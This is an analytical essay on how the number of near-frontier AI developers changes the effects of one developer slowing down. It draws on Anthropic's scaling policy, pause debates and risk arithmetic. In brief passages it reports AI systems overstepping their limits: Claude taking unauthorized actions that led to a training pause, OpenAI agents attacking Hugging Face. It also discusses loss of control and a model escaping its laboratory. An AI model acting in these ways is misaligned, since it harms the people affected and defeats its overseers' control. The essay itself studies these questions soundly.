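# How the number of leading AI developers changes the effect of slowing one of them

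## What slowing one AI developer can change

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Its researchers run many small experiments to find better methods. They use the best ones in pretraining, a very large run in which a new model learns from text and other data, and then in reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever scored well. The company tests the resulting model, uses it internally and usually sells access to it. All of this takes a great deal of computing power, or "compute". According to *Leading AI companies*, a dataset maintained by the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

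Few organisations can afford to compete. The main ones are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and Meta in the West, and DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai in China. How many of them are close to the best depends on how one measures capability and how small a gap counts as close.

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability that any developer has reached at a given date. A developer's lead is the number of months by which it is ahead of the next developer, and a near-frontier developer is one whose best model is no more than a stated number of months behind the frontier. Where the frontier lies depends on whether one counts models that the public cannot use. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, which were unusually good at finding security flaws in software, in February 2026. It made them generally available only in June, according to Constantin's *I take responsibility*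 (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the company's lead at several months, so for part of that spring the frontier of unreleased models was well above the frontier of released ones.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development on a single Saturday in September 2026. Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories accepted that no laboratory could realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Some companies then slowed parts of their work alone anyway. The effect of such a step depends a good deal on how many other companies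 are close behind.

### Kinds of slowing

A slowdown is any cut in the rate of one developer's capability research, the work that makes models more capable. The company may choose the cut, or someone else may impose it. People use the word for several different things.

The most visible form of slowing is a pause in training. In November 2026 Anthropic put off the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, the company wanted time to guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment (roughly, how reliably the model does what its developers and users intend). OpenAI also delayed training of its most powerful models in 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training,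 urges AI guardrails*). Some pauses are much smaller, such as the brief halt to some training and some cybersecurity tests covered in Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

Anthropic continued its smaller experiments while pretraining was paused, and Amodei expected them to make up some of the lost time, though far from all of it. The six-week delay should therefore set the company back by less than six weeks, unless Anthropic extends it, which Amodei said it might.

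A developer can also slow down without halting any training run, by cutting the share of its compute that goes to capability research. The same chips can train new models, test ideas, serve customers or run safety experiments, so moving them from one use to another changes the pace. Moving staff does too. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, along with the delay, Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to alignment, security and monitoring. Cuts of this kind are hard to see from outside because there is no missed date.

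A newer way to slow a developer is to delay its use of its own new models in research, which makes sense only because AI models now do much of the work of AI research. Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model in capability research. During the wait, the company still has all its staff and chips but works with an older model. Amodei wants legislation to set a much longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

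A release hold is different from a slowdown. The company finishes a model but delays offering it to the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos between February and June, when only a small group of partners working on cyber defence had access. A hold need not slow research, because the staff and training chips stay where they were and the company can use the model internally to write code and run experiments for its successor. This help can be substantial. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports that Claude, the company's family of models, writes more than 80% of its new production code. A hold may even free some chips that would otherwise have served customers.

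A company that holds back a finished model gives up sales and its place among released models. Suppose a company finishes a model in February and a rival finishes an equal one in June. If the company holds its model until June and the rival releases immediately, the company loses its four-month lead in released models but keeps its lead in unreleased ones. Amodei estimated that holding back Mythos "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of Anthropic's lead. That is a real commercial loss, but it is weak evidence that research slowed at Anthropic or anywhere else.

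A hold can also slow a developer, because lost sales leave less money for compute later. Some holds apply to internal use too. Rojas reported that Anthropic had limited the full internal deployment of one frontier model until it had done more testing. This takes a tool away from the company's own researchers, so it could well slow them.

Finally, outsiders can impose constraints on a developer. In mid-2026 Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and the government forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6, as Fortune (2026) reported. Both measures limited who could use finished models, so they were closer to imposed release holds than to imposed slowdowns. A government would be imposing a slowdown if it capped a company's compute or refused it a licence for a training run.

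Unlike a company's own decision to slow down, an outside constraint can be a common rule that limits the speed of every near-frontier developer at once. Companies may have selfish reasons to want such a rule. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a summary of a formal model of competing AI firms, Bueno de Mesquita, one of the model's authors, points out that shared limits relieve each firm of the pressure to give up safety in order to keep pace. The effect of one company slowing alone depends mostly on who would overtake whom, which matters much less under a common rule.

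### A comparison of two worlds

The marginal effect of a slowdown is the difference between a world in which one developer slows down and the same world in which it doesn't. Both worlds have the same rivals, chip factories and laws at the moment of the decision. Any difference afterwards, including how the rivals respond, is part of the effect.

Comparing the frontier before and after a slowdown does not show what the slowdown changed, because we cannot observe what would have happened without it. Suppose Anthropic starts a delayed training run in January and a rival announces a better model in February. The delay might still have slowed the rival, which might have been ready sooner if Anthropic had kept up the pressure or if there had been a new Claude model to learn from. If rivals announced nothing that winter, that would not show that the delay had slowed them, because they might have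 had nothing to announce anyway.

The marginal effect has two main parts. The first, the pace effect, is how much later the frontier reaches a given level of capability because one developer slowed. To measure it, one picks a level, such as the ability to carry out AI research without human help, and compares when the first developer reaches it with and without the slowdown. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly defines pacing by when AIs above a specified capability level appear, within one country or internationally.

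The pace effect can be much smaller than the delay at the slowed company. A six-week delay at one company may not delay the frontier at all, because another developer reaches the same capability on time. Replacement is when rivals reach a capability soon after the slowed developer would have. Most of the disagreement about the pace effect is about how quickly replacement happens.

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers spent that time on alignment. In 2023, models were too weak for researchers to learn much from extra time. The estimate is open to doubt, but it gives a sense of scale. A six-week delay at one company is a small fraction of a year, even if it delays the frontier by the full six weeks.

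The leadership effect is the change that results from a different developer, perhaps a less careful one, being ahead. The case for caring about this is that developers differ. According to Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the size of the risk depends on what safeguards developers put in, how carefully they train a model, and whether they are willing to hold it back when something looks wrong. A developer can also influence its competitors. Amodei tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and reports that after a few such messages those companies take much more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top" and thinks it works better, though not only, when the developer using it is ahead.

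In Anthropic's June essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation they think is missing. They also warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up.

A slowed company's loss of the lead does harm only if that company is more careful than the one that replaces it, and this is in dispute. Nolan reported that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, declared in November 2026 that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory. People who think the leading companies are all about equally reckless will put the leadership effect near zero, and those who think the slowed company was the worst of them will count its loss of the lead as a gain.

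### Two developers, or eight

Suppose an industry has two developers, and the more careful one is some months ahead. If it slows down, only its rival can advance the frontier in its place, and the rival still needs months to reach the point where the leader would have been. The slowdown delays the frontier for that time. If the leader slows by less than its lead, it also stays in front. AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* makes much the same point about a single safety-conscious company with a clear lead, which could move cautiously, whereas several leading companies might race.

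But if the leader slows for longer than that, the less careful company moves ahead and trains and guards the world's most capable models according to its own habits. In this industry, one company's slowdown has a large effect in both respects.

Suppose instead that there are eight developers, all within a few months of one another, and the careful one is again in front and slows down. Only one of the other seven has to reach the next level on time, and one of them probably will, so the frontier advances almost on schedule and the slowdown achieves very little.

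The careful company has also given up very little by slowing down. Had it kept going, it would have had the best model for a few weeks before a second company matched it, and then a third. Its safeguards would have covered only its own models, because each company would have chosen its own. A criminal looking for a poorly guarded model can use the fourth best if it is good enough for the job, and a careless training run can go wrong at any of the eight companies.

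Both pictures are simplified. If seven of eight developers were two years behind the leader, slowing the leader would have much the same effect as if it were the only developer. The effect also depends on whether additional developers bring their own compute and talent or divide up what was already there.

Still, the comparison shows that having more close rivals weakens both a company's argument for staying ahead and its critics' argument that stopping it would slow AI development. People tend to notice this only for the argument they dislike. A company under pressure to stop will say that the others would carry on. If that is true, the others will also soon have whatever it builds, so its claim that it must stay in front for everyone's sake is much weaker. A critic can argue that the company's lead protects nobody because it is one of many, and overlook that its stopping would then not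 delay AI development much either.

The number of developers also doesn't determine on its own whether slowing one of them is worthwhile. If going from two developers to eight reduced the pace effect and the leadership effect by the same proportion, a slowdown that was worthwhile with two would still be worthwhile with eight, though its net benefit would be smaller. The answer could change if one effect shrank by a larger proportion than the other.

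The leading developer may also set the pace for the others. Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic's racing induces others to race, and that a company can set a good example from second place. If they are right about the acceleration, slowing the leader might delay seven rivals as much as it would delay one.

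This leads to three views. The first is that the other developers would carry on regardless, so a company that slows alone loses its influence and gains the world almost no time. The second is that leading matters less when there are many rivals, so a company that slows gives up little and has less excuse for hurrying. The third is that the leaders speed up the others, so slowing one leader can slow the field even when it is crowded.

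The people who hold these views disagree about how many developers are close enough to the frontier to take a slowed company's place, and about how much one company's slowdown delays frontier progress if its rivals keep to their plans. Rivals may instead speed up to take the lead or ease off because they face less pressure, and there is disagreement about which response becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. They also disagree about whether the pace effect or the leadership effect shrinks faster as developers are added.

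## The case that the others would carry on regardless

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 it withdrew the promise, mainly because it could not count on its competitors to stop too. In explaining the decision, it made a careful case that a company that slows down alone achieves little and may even do harm.

The promise was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules about which safeguards the company must have before it trains or releases a model. The rules were conditional. If a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, for example, Anthropic had to hold it back until stricter protections against misuse and theft were ready.

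The first version of Anthropic's policy already had an exception for reckless competitors, and later wording broadened it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, compares the versions. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its own limits only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, Anthropic could loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards and in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it loosened them, it would also acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

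Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, lists the safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and separately recommends a more demanding list for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer commits to meeting the industry-wide list by itself. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It says that if one developer paused to build safeguards while the rest went ahead without any, the least careful companies would determine how fast the industry moved, and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

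Anthropic (2026) had reasons for the change besides competition. In announcing it, the company admitted that its danger thresholds had turned out to be vague. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower, more thorough studies had not shown that the risk was high. A company that cannot tell whether its own model is dangerous will struggle to persuade others to stop. A single company may also be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place. Anthropic cited a report by RAND, an American research institute, which judged that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". A promise to pause until such protection was ready could have meant a very long pause.

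### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic has retained two promises to delay its models, and both depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

Under one promise, Anthropic will hold back if it has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will do so until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The other promise applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model or is about to can make the same kind of argument. Anthropic will then match their level of safety and delay its own models until it does.

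Both promises are less likely to bind in an industry with many developers. A clear lead is harder to get over seven companies than over one. The condition that every competitor be safe also becomes harder to meet as the number of competitors grows. If each competitor independently has an 80% chance of being safe, the condition holds 80% of the time with one competitor and 21% of the time with seven. Real companies are not independent, since a single law or technical advance could make all of them safer at once. But one unsafe competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. So the number of developers affects whether a company slows down, as well as what happens if it does.

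In Anthropic's June 2026 essay, Favaro and Clark doubted that a lone pause would achieve much, but they also described when the company would join a wider one. Anthropic expected that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and this could be reliably verified. This forecast of the company's own behaviour is much weaker than a commitment.

Favaro and Clark's condition is also demanding, because they wanted several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop on the same terms and agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a laboratory that secretly continued could take the lead. Each additional developer adds to the inspections needed and to the risk that someone cheats. Antitrust law may also limit what the companies can agree among themselves.

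Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while it was still a front-runner. That is a reason for suspicion, because a joint pause would preserve its position. Defenders of the company argue instead that a leader is in the best position to propose a joint pause, because rivals who think they are winning have no reason to accept one. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reported a similar point about countries from Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, who did not think that China would be discussing AI with the United States if China were leading. On this view, a company that pauses alone also gives up some of its power to bring about a joint pause.

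### China as the rival

Bessent also put the argument bluntly in September 2026, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. In June, he had already called a Chinese lead the biggest risk, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

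The two governments have agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents, and they expect to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But their dialogue on AI safety includes no commitment to slow development, as *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted.

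Bessent treats each country as a single competitor, so the number of companies in each does not affect his argument. In April he put the American lead at three to six months, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). If several American companies are ahead of every Chinese one, one of them can slow down and the others will keep the American lead. His argument is therefore much stronger against a rule that slows all American companies but no Chinese ones than against one company slowing by itself. An American company cannot easily claim both that its domestic rivals would replace it immediately and that its pause would put China ahead.

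### The steps of the argument

The argument for the weak conclusion, that slowing alone achieves little, has four premises:

1. At least one rival is close enough to reach the next level of capability at about the time the slowed company would have. More rivals make this more likely.
2. At least one of those rivals keeps going. More rivals make this more likely too, because it takes only one.
3. The rivals can make progress without the slowed company's work to learn from. This depends more on who supplies the ideas than on how many companies there are.
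4. The slowdown does not lead to a common rule, for instance by alarming a government into acting. This depends mostly on politics.

If all four are true, the frontier advances almost on schedule. The strong conclusion, that slowing alone does harm, needs three more premises:

5. The company that takes over the lead is less careful than the one that slowed. This depends on which company is next in line, and the number of companies doesn't settle it.
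6. A company at the front can make AI safer in ways that a company further back cannot, through its research, its example or its influence on laws. This becomes less plausible with more rivals.
7. The harm from losing that position is greater than whatever the slowdown gained, such as a short delay or more staff time for safety work.

People often move from the weak conclusion to the strong one. Favaro and Clark mostly defend the weak one and say only that harm would follow if the least cautious developers caught up. Anthropic is similarly guarded in its Responsible Scaling Policy, writing that a lone pause "could result in a world that is less safe". Bessent states the strong conclusion without conditions.

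The strong conclusion requires Anthropic to be more careful than its rivals, and even people inside the company disagree about whether it is. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, writing that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon's account of the danger. Axios reported that Hubinger believed the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. If Coxon is right, the argument supports only the weak conclusion.

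The AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that the leader can do something alone. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Howard proposed that the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else gets access to it. Howard, who does not want a slowdown but was addressing people who do, thought that the frontier would then stand still by definition. But the proposal works only until another company builds a better model, perhaps with the help of the first one. Each new leader would then have to hold back too. With many companies close behind, this would soon amount to a rule for all of them.

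### When one company's risk adds to another's

Even if the weak conclusion is right and the frontier advances on schedule, the slowdown may still change the total risk. GovAI's brief examines a related claim, that a company may weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released an equally capable model with poorer ones. At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 allowed for some comparison of this kind: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI set the most explicit conditions. It would have to rigorously confirm the competitor's lapse, publicly announce its own change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

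Weakening safeguards is different from refusing to slow down, but the reasoning for both is that one more company taking a risk changes nothing if someone else is already taking it.

The reasoning is most plausible for deliberate misuse. A terrorist who can already get help from one model may gain little from a second. But Williams and colleagues say this holds only if the terrorist knows the other model would help, can easily switch to it, and would not benefit from using the two together. They doubt all three conditions and think the last is unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more harm in combination.

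The harm from accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, grows with the number of people who use a badly protected model. A company that holds back such a model therefore reduces the harm, unless its customers move to a competitor's model that is just as badly protected.

The reasoning is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system acts on its own and people cannot stop it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of causing such an event. Two such models could double the chance, and they might make things worse by exchanging code and strategies.

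The same example extends to more developers if each runs one such model and the chances are independent. With two developers, the chance of at least one loss of control is just under 2%, and stopping one of them removes about 1 percentage point. With eight developers, the chance is 7.7%, and stopping one removes 0.9 points. One company therefore reduces the risk by almost as much when seven others carry on as when only one does.

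The result is very different if each model is extremely dangerous. If each developer's model has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, stopping one of two developers cuts the total risk from 51% to 30%. Stopping one of eight cuts it only from 94% to 92%, because one of the others will probably cause a disaster anyway. So "they would do it anyway" is a better excuse for someone who thinks each company is very likely to lose control of its models than for someone who thinks each poses a small risk.

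This benefit comes only from having one fewer risky model in the world, and is separate from the pace and leadership effects. It lasts only as long as the company holds back, unless the company uses the time to make the model safer. It also depends on the company not using the model internally, because a model can escape from the laboratory that built it even if it is never sold.

Another difficulty is that the company itself judges whether carrying on is justified. To do so, it has to estimate how capable its competitors' models are and how good their safeguards are. Companies have trouble assessing even their own models. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 with stricter protections while it was still working out whether the model needed them. Companies also keep some of their safeguards secret from one another, and they have a commercial interest in believing that their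 competitors are careless.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy deals with part of this problem. If the company judges industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must approve the decision. These disclosures let outsiders check some of the reasoning, though Anthropic still makes the decision.

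### How the argument affects the race

Every company can use this argument at once, saying that its own contribution is small, and the claim sounds more plausible the more companies there are. Williams and colleagues call the result a "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk, each reasonable alone, can add up to a large one that nobody chose. A single careless company can also cause a sudden drop in standards if the others cut their safeguards to keep up.

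The premise that rivals will keep going may also be partly self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that endorsing "race logic" makes other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety and emboldens people who want to continue regardless of the danger. If the company with the strongest reputation for caution announces that no company can reasonably stop alone, its competitors have less reason to try.

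Mowshowitz also objected that the new policy lets Anthropic be the first developer to cross a threshold. The old exception allowed it to lower its safeguards after another developer had crossed one or was about to. If Anthropic goes first, its own addition to the risk may not be small. It has promised to hold back when it has a clear lead, but that promise doesn't apply when rivals are close. The justification for going ahead now depends partly on what other developers might soon do. Mowshowitz feared that this reasoning would be used to excuse almost any risk, though he thought it better for Anthropic to admit that it would not keep the old commitments than to break them quietly.

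Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it had made those commitments, argued for dropping them. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky thinks that companies know too little to choose binding commitments well, and that Anthropic had chosen some badly. Karnofsky wrote that things might be different if there were "strong and broad political will" to slow AI down as much as safety required, but saw no such will. Karnofsky objects to promising a lone pause in advance, but does not rule one out and has written down privately when one would be a good idea.

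In a remark Mowshowitz also quotes, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said more simply that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. Other defenders of the change expect companies not far behind to treat a pause as an opportunity and to find it easier to raise money and recruit staff as a result.

The laboratories' endorsement of a slower pace and the "Pacing the Frontier" petition both came within seven months of Karnofsky's remark about political will. They weaken the claim that nobody is interested in slowing down, but they do not show that any of these companies would keep to a slower pace while a competitor carried on. I.M.J. McInnis, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that developers are partly responsible for political will, since they could tell the public that a pause is possible and desirable. A company that plays down the possibility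 of a pause helps to keep political will weak, and then cites that weakness as a reason to continue.

Companies also help determine how many rivals there are by taking part, which a company overlooks when it says "there are plenty of others." A successful newcomer shows investors that catching up is possible. It also trains people who may leave to start competitors, as Anthropic's founders did after working at OpenAI.

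People were already arguing about the size of this effect in 2023. Supporters of having a careful company at the frontier thought it was small, because many competitors would keep up the pressure whatever one company did. Critics replied that hardly anyone else had released models as good as those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so without Anthropic, OpenAI could have taken its time over new products. The supporters answered that releasing a product earlier does not bring the most powerful AI forward by the same amount, because research continues while a finished product waits. They also thought that one more company made less difference once ChatGPT's release had drawn attention and money to the field.

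Nobody has measured how much of the later investment would have come anyway, and the share probably changed over time, because the tenth company to join an industry attracts fewer imitators than the second. But a company that helped to crowd the field cannot undo that by pausing later, because the investors have already been persuaded and the competitors already exist. It may now be true that the others would carry on regardless, and this may be a good reason not to expect much from a pause, but it is a poor defence of the earlier decision to join the race.

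## The case that leadership counts for less among many rivals

The argument against slowing down rests on the premise that if one company slows, a rival will soon reach the same capability. But if the company builds something dangerous, a rival that close can build it too a few months later. Being first therefore protects people only for those months, and the company gives up little by letting someone else go first.

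The two arguments depend on different rivals. The nearest rival, careful or not, determines how quickly others make up for a slowdown, but a careful leader protects people only until the nearest careless rival catches up. Suppose a careful company has a careful rival one month behind it and a careless one eight months behind. If the company slows down, the careful rival takes the lead and is still seven months ahead of the careless one. If the careless rival is instead only a month behind, the company's lead keeps that rival out of first place for a month. The company's lead matters a great deal only if the next developer is careless and far behind, which becomes less likely as more developers join the industry.

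### What a careful company hopes to gain by leading

People who want a careful company in the lead hope it will gain time for safety work, a better chance of building the system that determines what happens next, influence over rivals and lawmakers, and a larger share of talent and revenue. Adding rivals affects these benefits in different ways.

The simplest benefit of a lead is time. A company that is four months ahead can stop improving its models for four months, study the ones it has, and still be level with the next company when it resumes. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, CA23 (2026) says that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control and then use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then.

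Having more developers shortens the leader's expected lead even if no rival gets faster. Suppose each developer is equally likely to reach some level of capability on any day of a given year. With two developers, the average gap between the first and the second is four months. With eight, it is about 40 days. A company can do useful tests in 40 days, but this is far less than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and any time the company uses for one delay is no longer available for a later one.

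Some people expect one AI system to be decisive. It might be so good at AI research that it makes a small lead permanent, or so powerful that its owner could stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. People in the field call stopping others in this way a "pivotal act". CA23 says that Anthropic's plan ends in a gamble on such an act, but Amodei writes that the company's strategy, the Race to the Top, does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

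If there is going to be a decisive system, it matters a great deal who builds it, however many rivals there are. But each company's chance of building it falls as rivals are added. Each of two equally placed developers would have a one in two chance, and each of eight would have a one in eight chance. Today's leader should have better odds than that, but leads have not lasted long. In the spring of 2026, Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* reported that the company to beat had changed from OpenAI to Google to Anthropic since the previous autumn, and that OpenAI was already catching up again. That account is partly about sales and reputation, so it is only a rough guide to who had the best models.

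Although a careful company is less likely to win when it has more rivals, its winning could do more good. More rivals make it more likely that one of them will try to win by cutting corners, so the alternative to a careful winner may be worse. Of all the reasons for wanting to lead, this one holds up best in a crowded industry, provided that a decisive system is possible.

A single developer's influence over norms and laws seems at first to shrink as the number of developers grows. When there are two, each company's practices make up half of the industry's, and a legislator can ask only two companies what is feasible. When there are eight, seven others can tell the legislator that a rule one company calls feasible is impractical, and a company that ignores a good practice is less conspicuous. Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic in 2026, argued that even now Anthropic's safety standards may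 have little effect on companies that do not trust it or talk to it, according to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026).

Talent and revenue support all of a developer's other work, including safety research, and they are not divided equally among the leading developers. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for work at Google DeepMind, left for Anthropic in 2026. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* cited industry analyses in which engineers were leaving DeepMind for Anthropic at a ratio of nearly 11 to 1. Anthropic also reached its revenue target for the end of 2026, $30 billion a year, eight months early.

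Even a large market share is insecure when customers have alternatives. Several business customers told Axios that they avoided long commitments to any one model so they could switch. A company in this position has to keep up with its rivals to keep its income, which makes it harder to use a lead for safety work. But it may not have to be first, since a company with the second or third best model can still sell a great deal and hire good people. The money is therefore mainly a reason to stay close to the frontier.

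### One careless developer is enough

For some AI risks, any one developer's model could cause a catastrophe. The world's safety from those risks depends heavily on the least careful developer, and a careful leader does not make that developer safer by being ahead of it.

Suppose a careless developer has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careful one has a 0.5% chance, and these risks are independent. With one careful developer and one careless one, the total risk is about 2.5%. It would be 4% if both were careless, so the careful developer's caution removes about 1.5 percentage points. With one careful developer and seven careless ones, the total risk is 13.6%, compared with 14.9% if all eight were careless. The careful developer's caution still removes 1.3 points, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the other seven.

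In this example, the company can train its own models carefully and guard them well from any position, and that care is worth as much in last place as in first. To justify leading, it has to point to something that leading adds, such as an effect on the other seven.

A careful developer's lead might still help among many rivals, through defence. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for protecting people against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. A company with the best model for finding security flaws can help software makers fix them before attackers get hold of a rival's model. A fixed flaw stays fixed whether attackers can choose from one other model or seven, so having more rivals does not reduce this benefit. Defenders have until an attacker can use an equally good model with poor safeguards, which may be later than when the next company catches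 up. Some defences also take much longer than others, since people can repair software in days but need months at best to develop a vaccine.

Having more developers also makes it more likely that at least one is careless. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which this carelessness occurs and then affects how all the other developers behave.

In their model, several teams race through a series of steps towards a large final prize. A team can follow safety precautions, which cost money and take time, or ignore them and move *s* times as fast. A team that always ignores them has a probability *p* of suffering a disaster that wipes out its gains. Teams tend to copy whichever behaviour has brought larger gains, so over time one of the two usually becomes the norm.

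When the prize is close, the teams as a group do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe whenever *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. If ignoring safety makes a team 1.5 times as fast, that means a disaster risk above 33%, and the number of teams makes no difference. But safe behaviour wins out only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(*N* × *H* × *s*),

where *N* is the number of teams and *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/*N*. With *s* at 1.5, this threshold is 78% for two teams and 94% for five. The same formula gives 97% for eight. Between the lower threshold and the upper one, everyone would be better off if all the teams were careful, but carelessness spreads anyway. Going from two teams to eight widens this range from 33–78% to 33–97%.

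Han and colleagues explain that a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. Careful teams then get almost nothing, so there is little reason to copy them. The thresholds stay the same even if a disaster also harms the careful teams, because those teams have already lost the prize.

The model assumes that all teams start level and that a team can only go faster by being less safe, so a careful team can never lead through better research, and careful teams lose if even one team is unsafe. The result also depends on the prize being close. When it is many steps away, careful strategies generally do better, because the income along the way matters more than the prize. The thresholds therefore can't be used to estimate the level of risk at which real companies would behave well. The model is more useful for showing that a careless entrant can do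 harm both through its own risk and by making care unprofitable for everyone else.

### People who doubt that being first is worth it

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September 2026. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested. In a series of posts, Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. He called accepting this race a "hubristic gamble". He argued that anyone who tries to solve alignment in such a hurry should be extraordinarily confident there is no better course.

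Coxon hoped American laboratories would agree to slow down, which he considered more feasible after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He also asked researchers elsewhere whether they should just keep working because "it's happening anyway".

He did not mention how many rivals Anthropic has, and his objection would apply to an industry of two companies. But the number matters to the belief he was attacking, that a company must build the technology itself because no one else will do it responsibly. Such a company has to build it before its rivals do and then somehow prevent them from building it badly, and both are harder with seven rivals than with one.

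*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic alignment lead who publicly backed Coxon, put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

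Hubinger and Marks supported Coxon's account of the danger, but that does not mean they agreed that Anthropic should stop trying to lead. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate that covers AI from every developer, so it is weak evidence of the value of Anthropic's position. His remark about the missing plan is more relevant. If even a careful company does not know how to align superintelligence, it protects nobody by building it first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly argued that a company can be better than the alternatives and still not be good enough. He thinks Anthropic looks very good if the problems are hard but within reach of its methods. If they are well beyond that, the outlook is grim whoever leads, and the number of rivals hardly matters.

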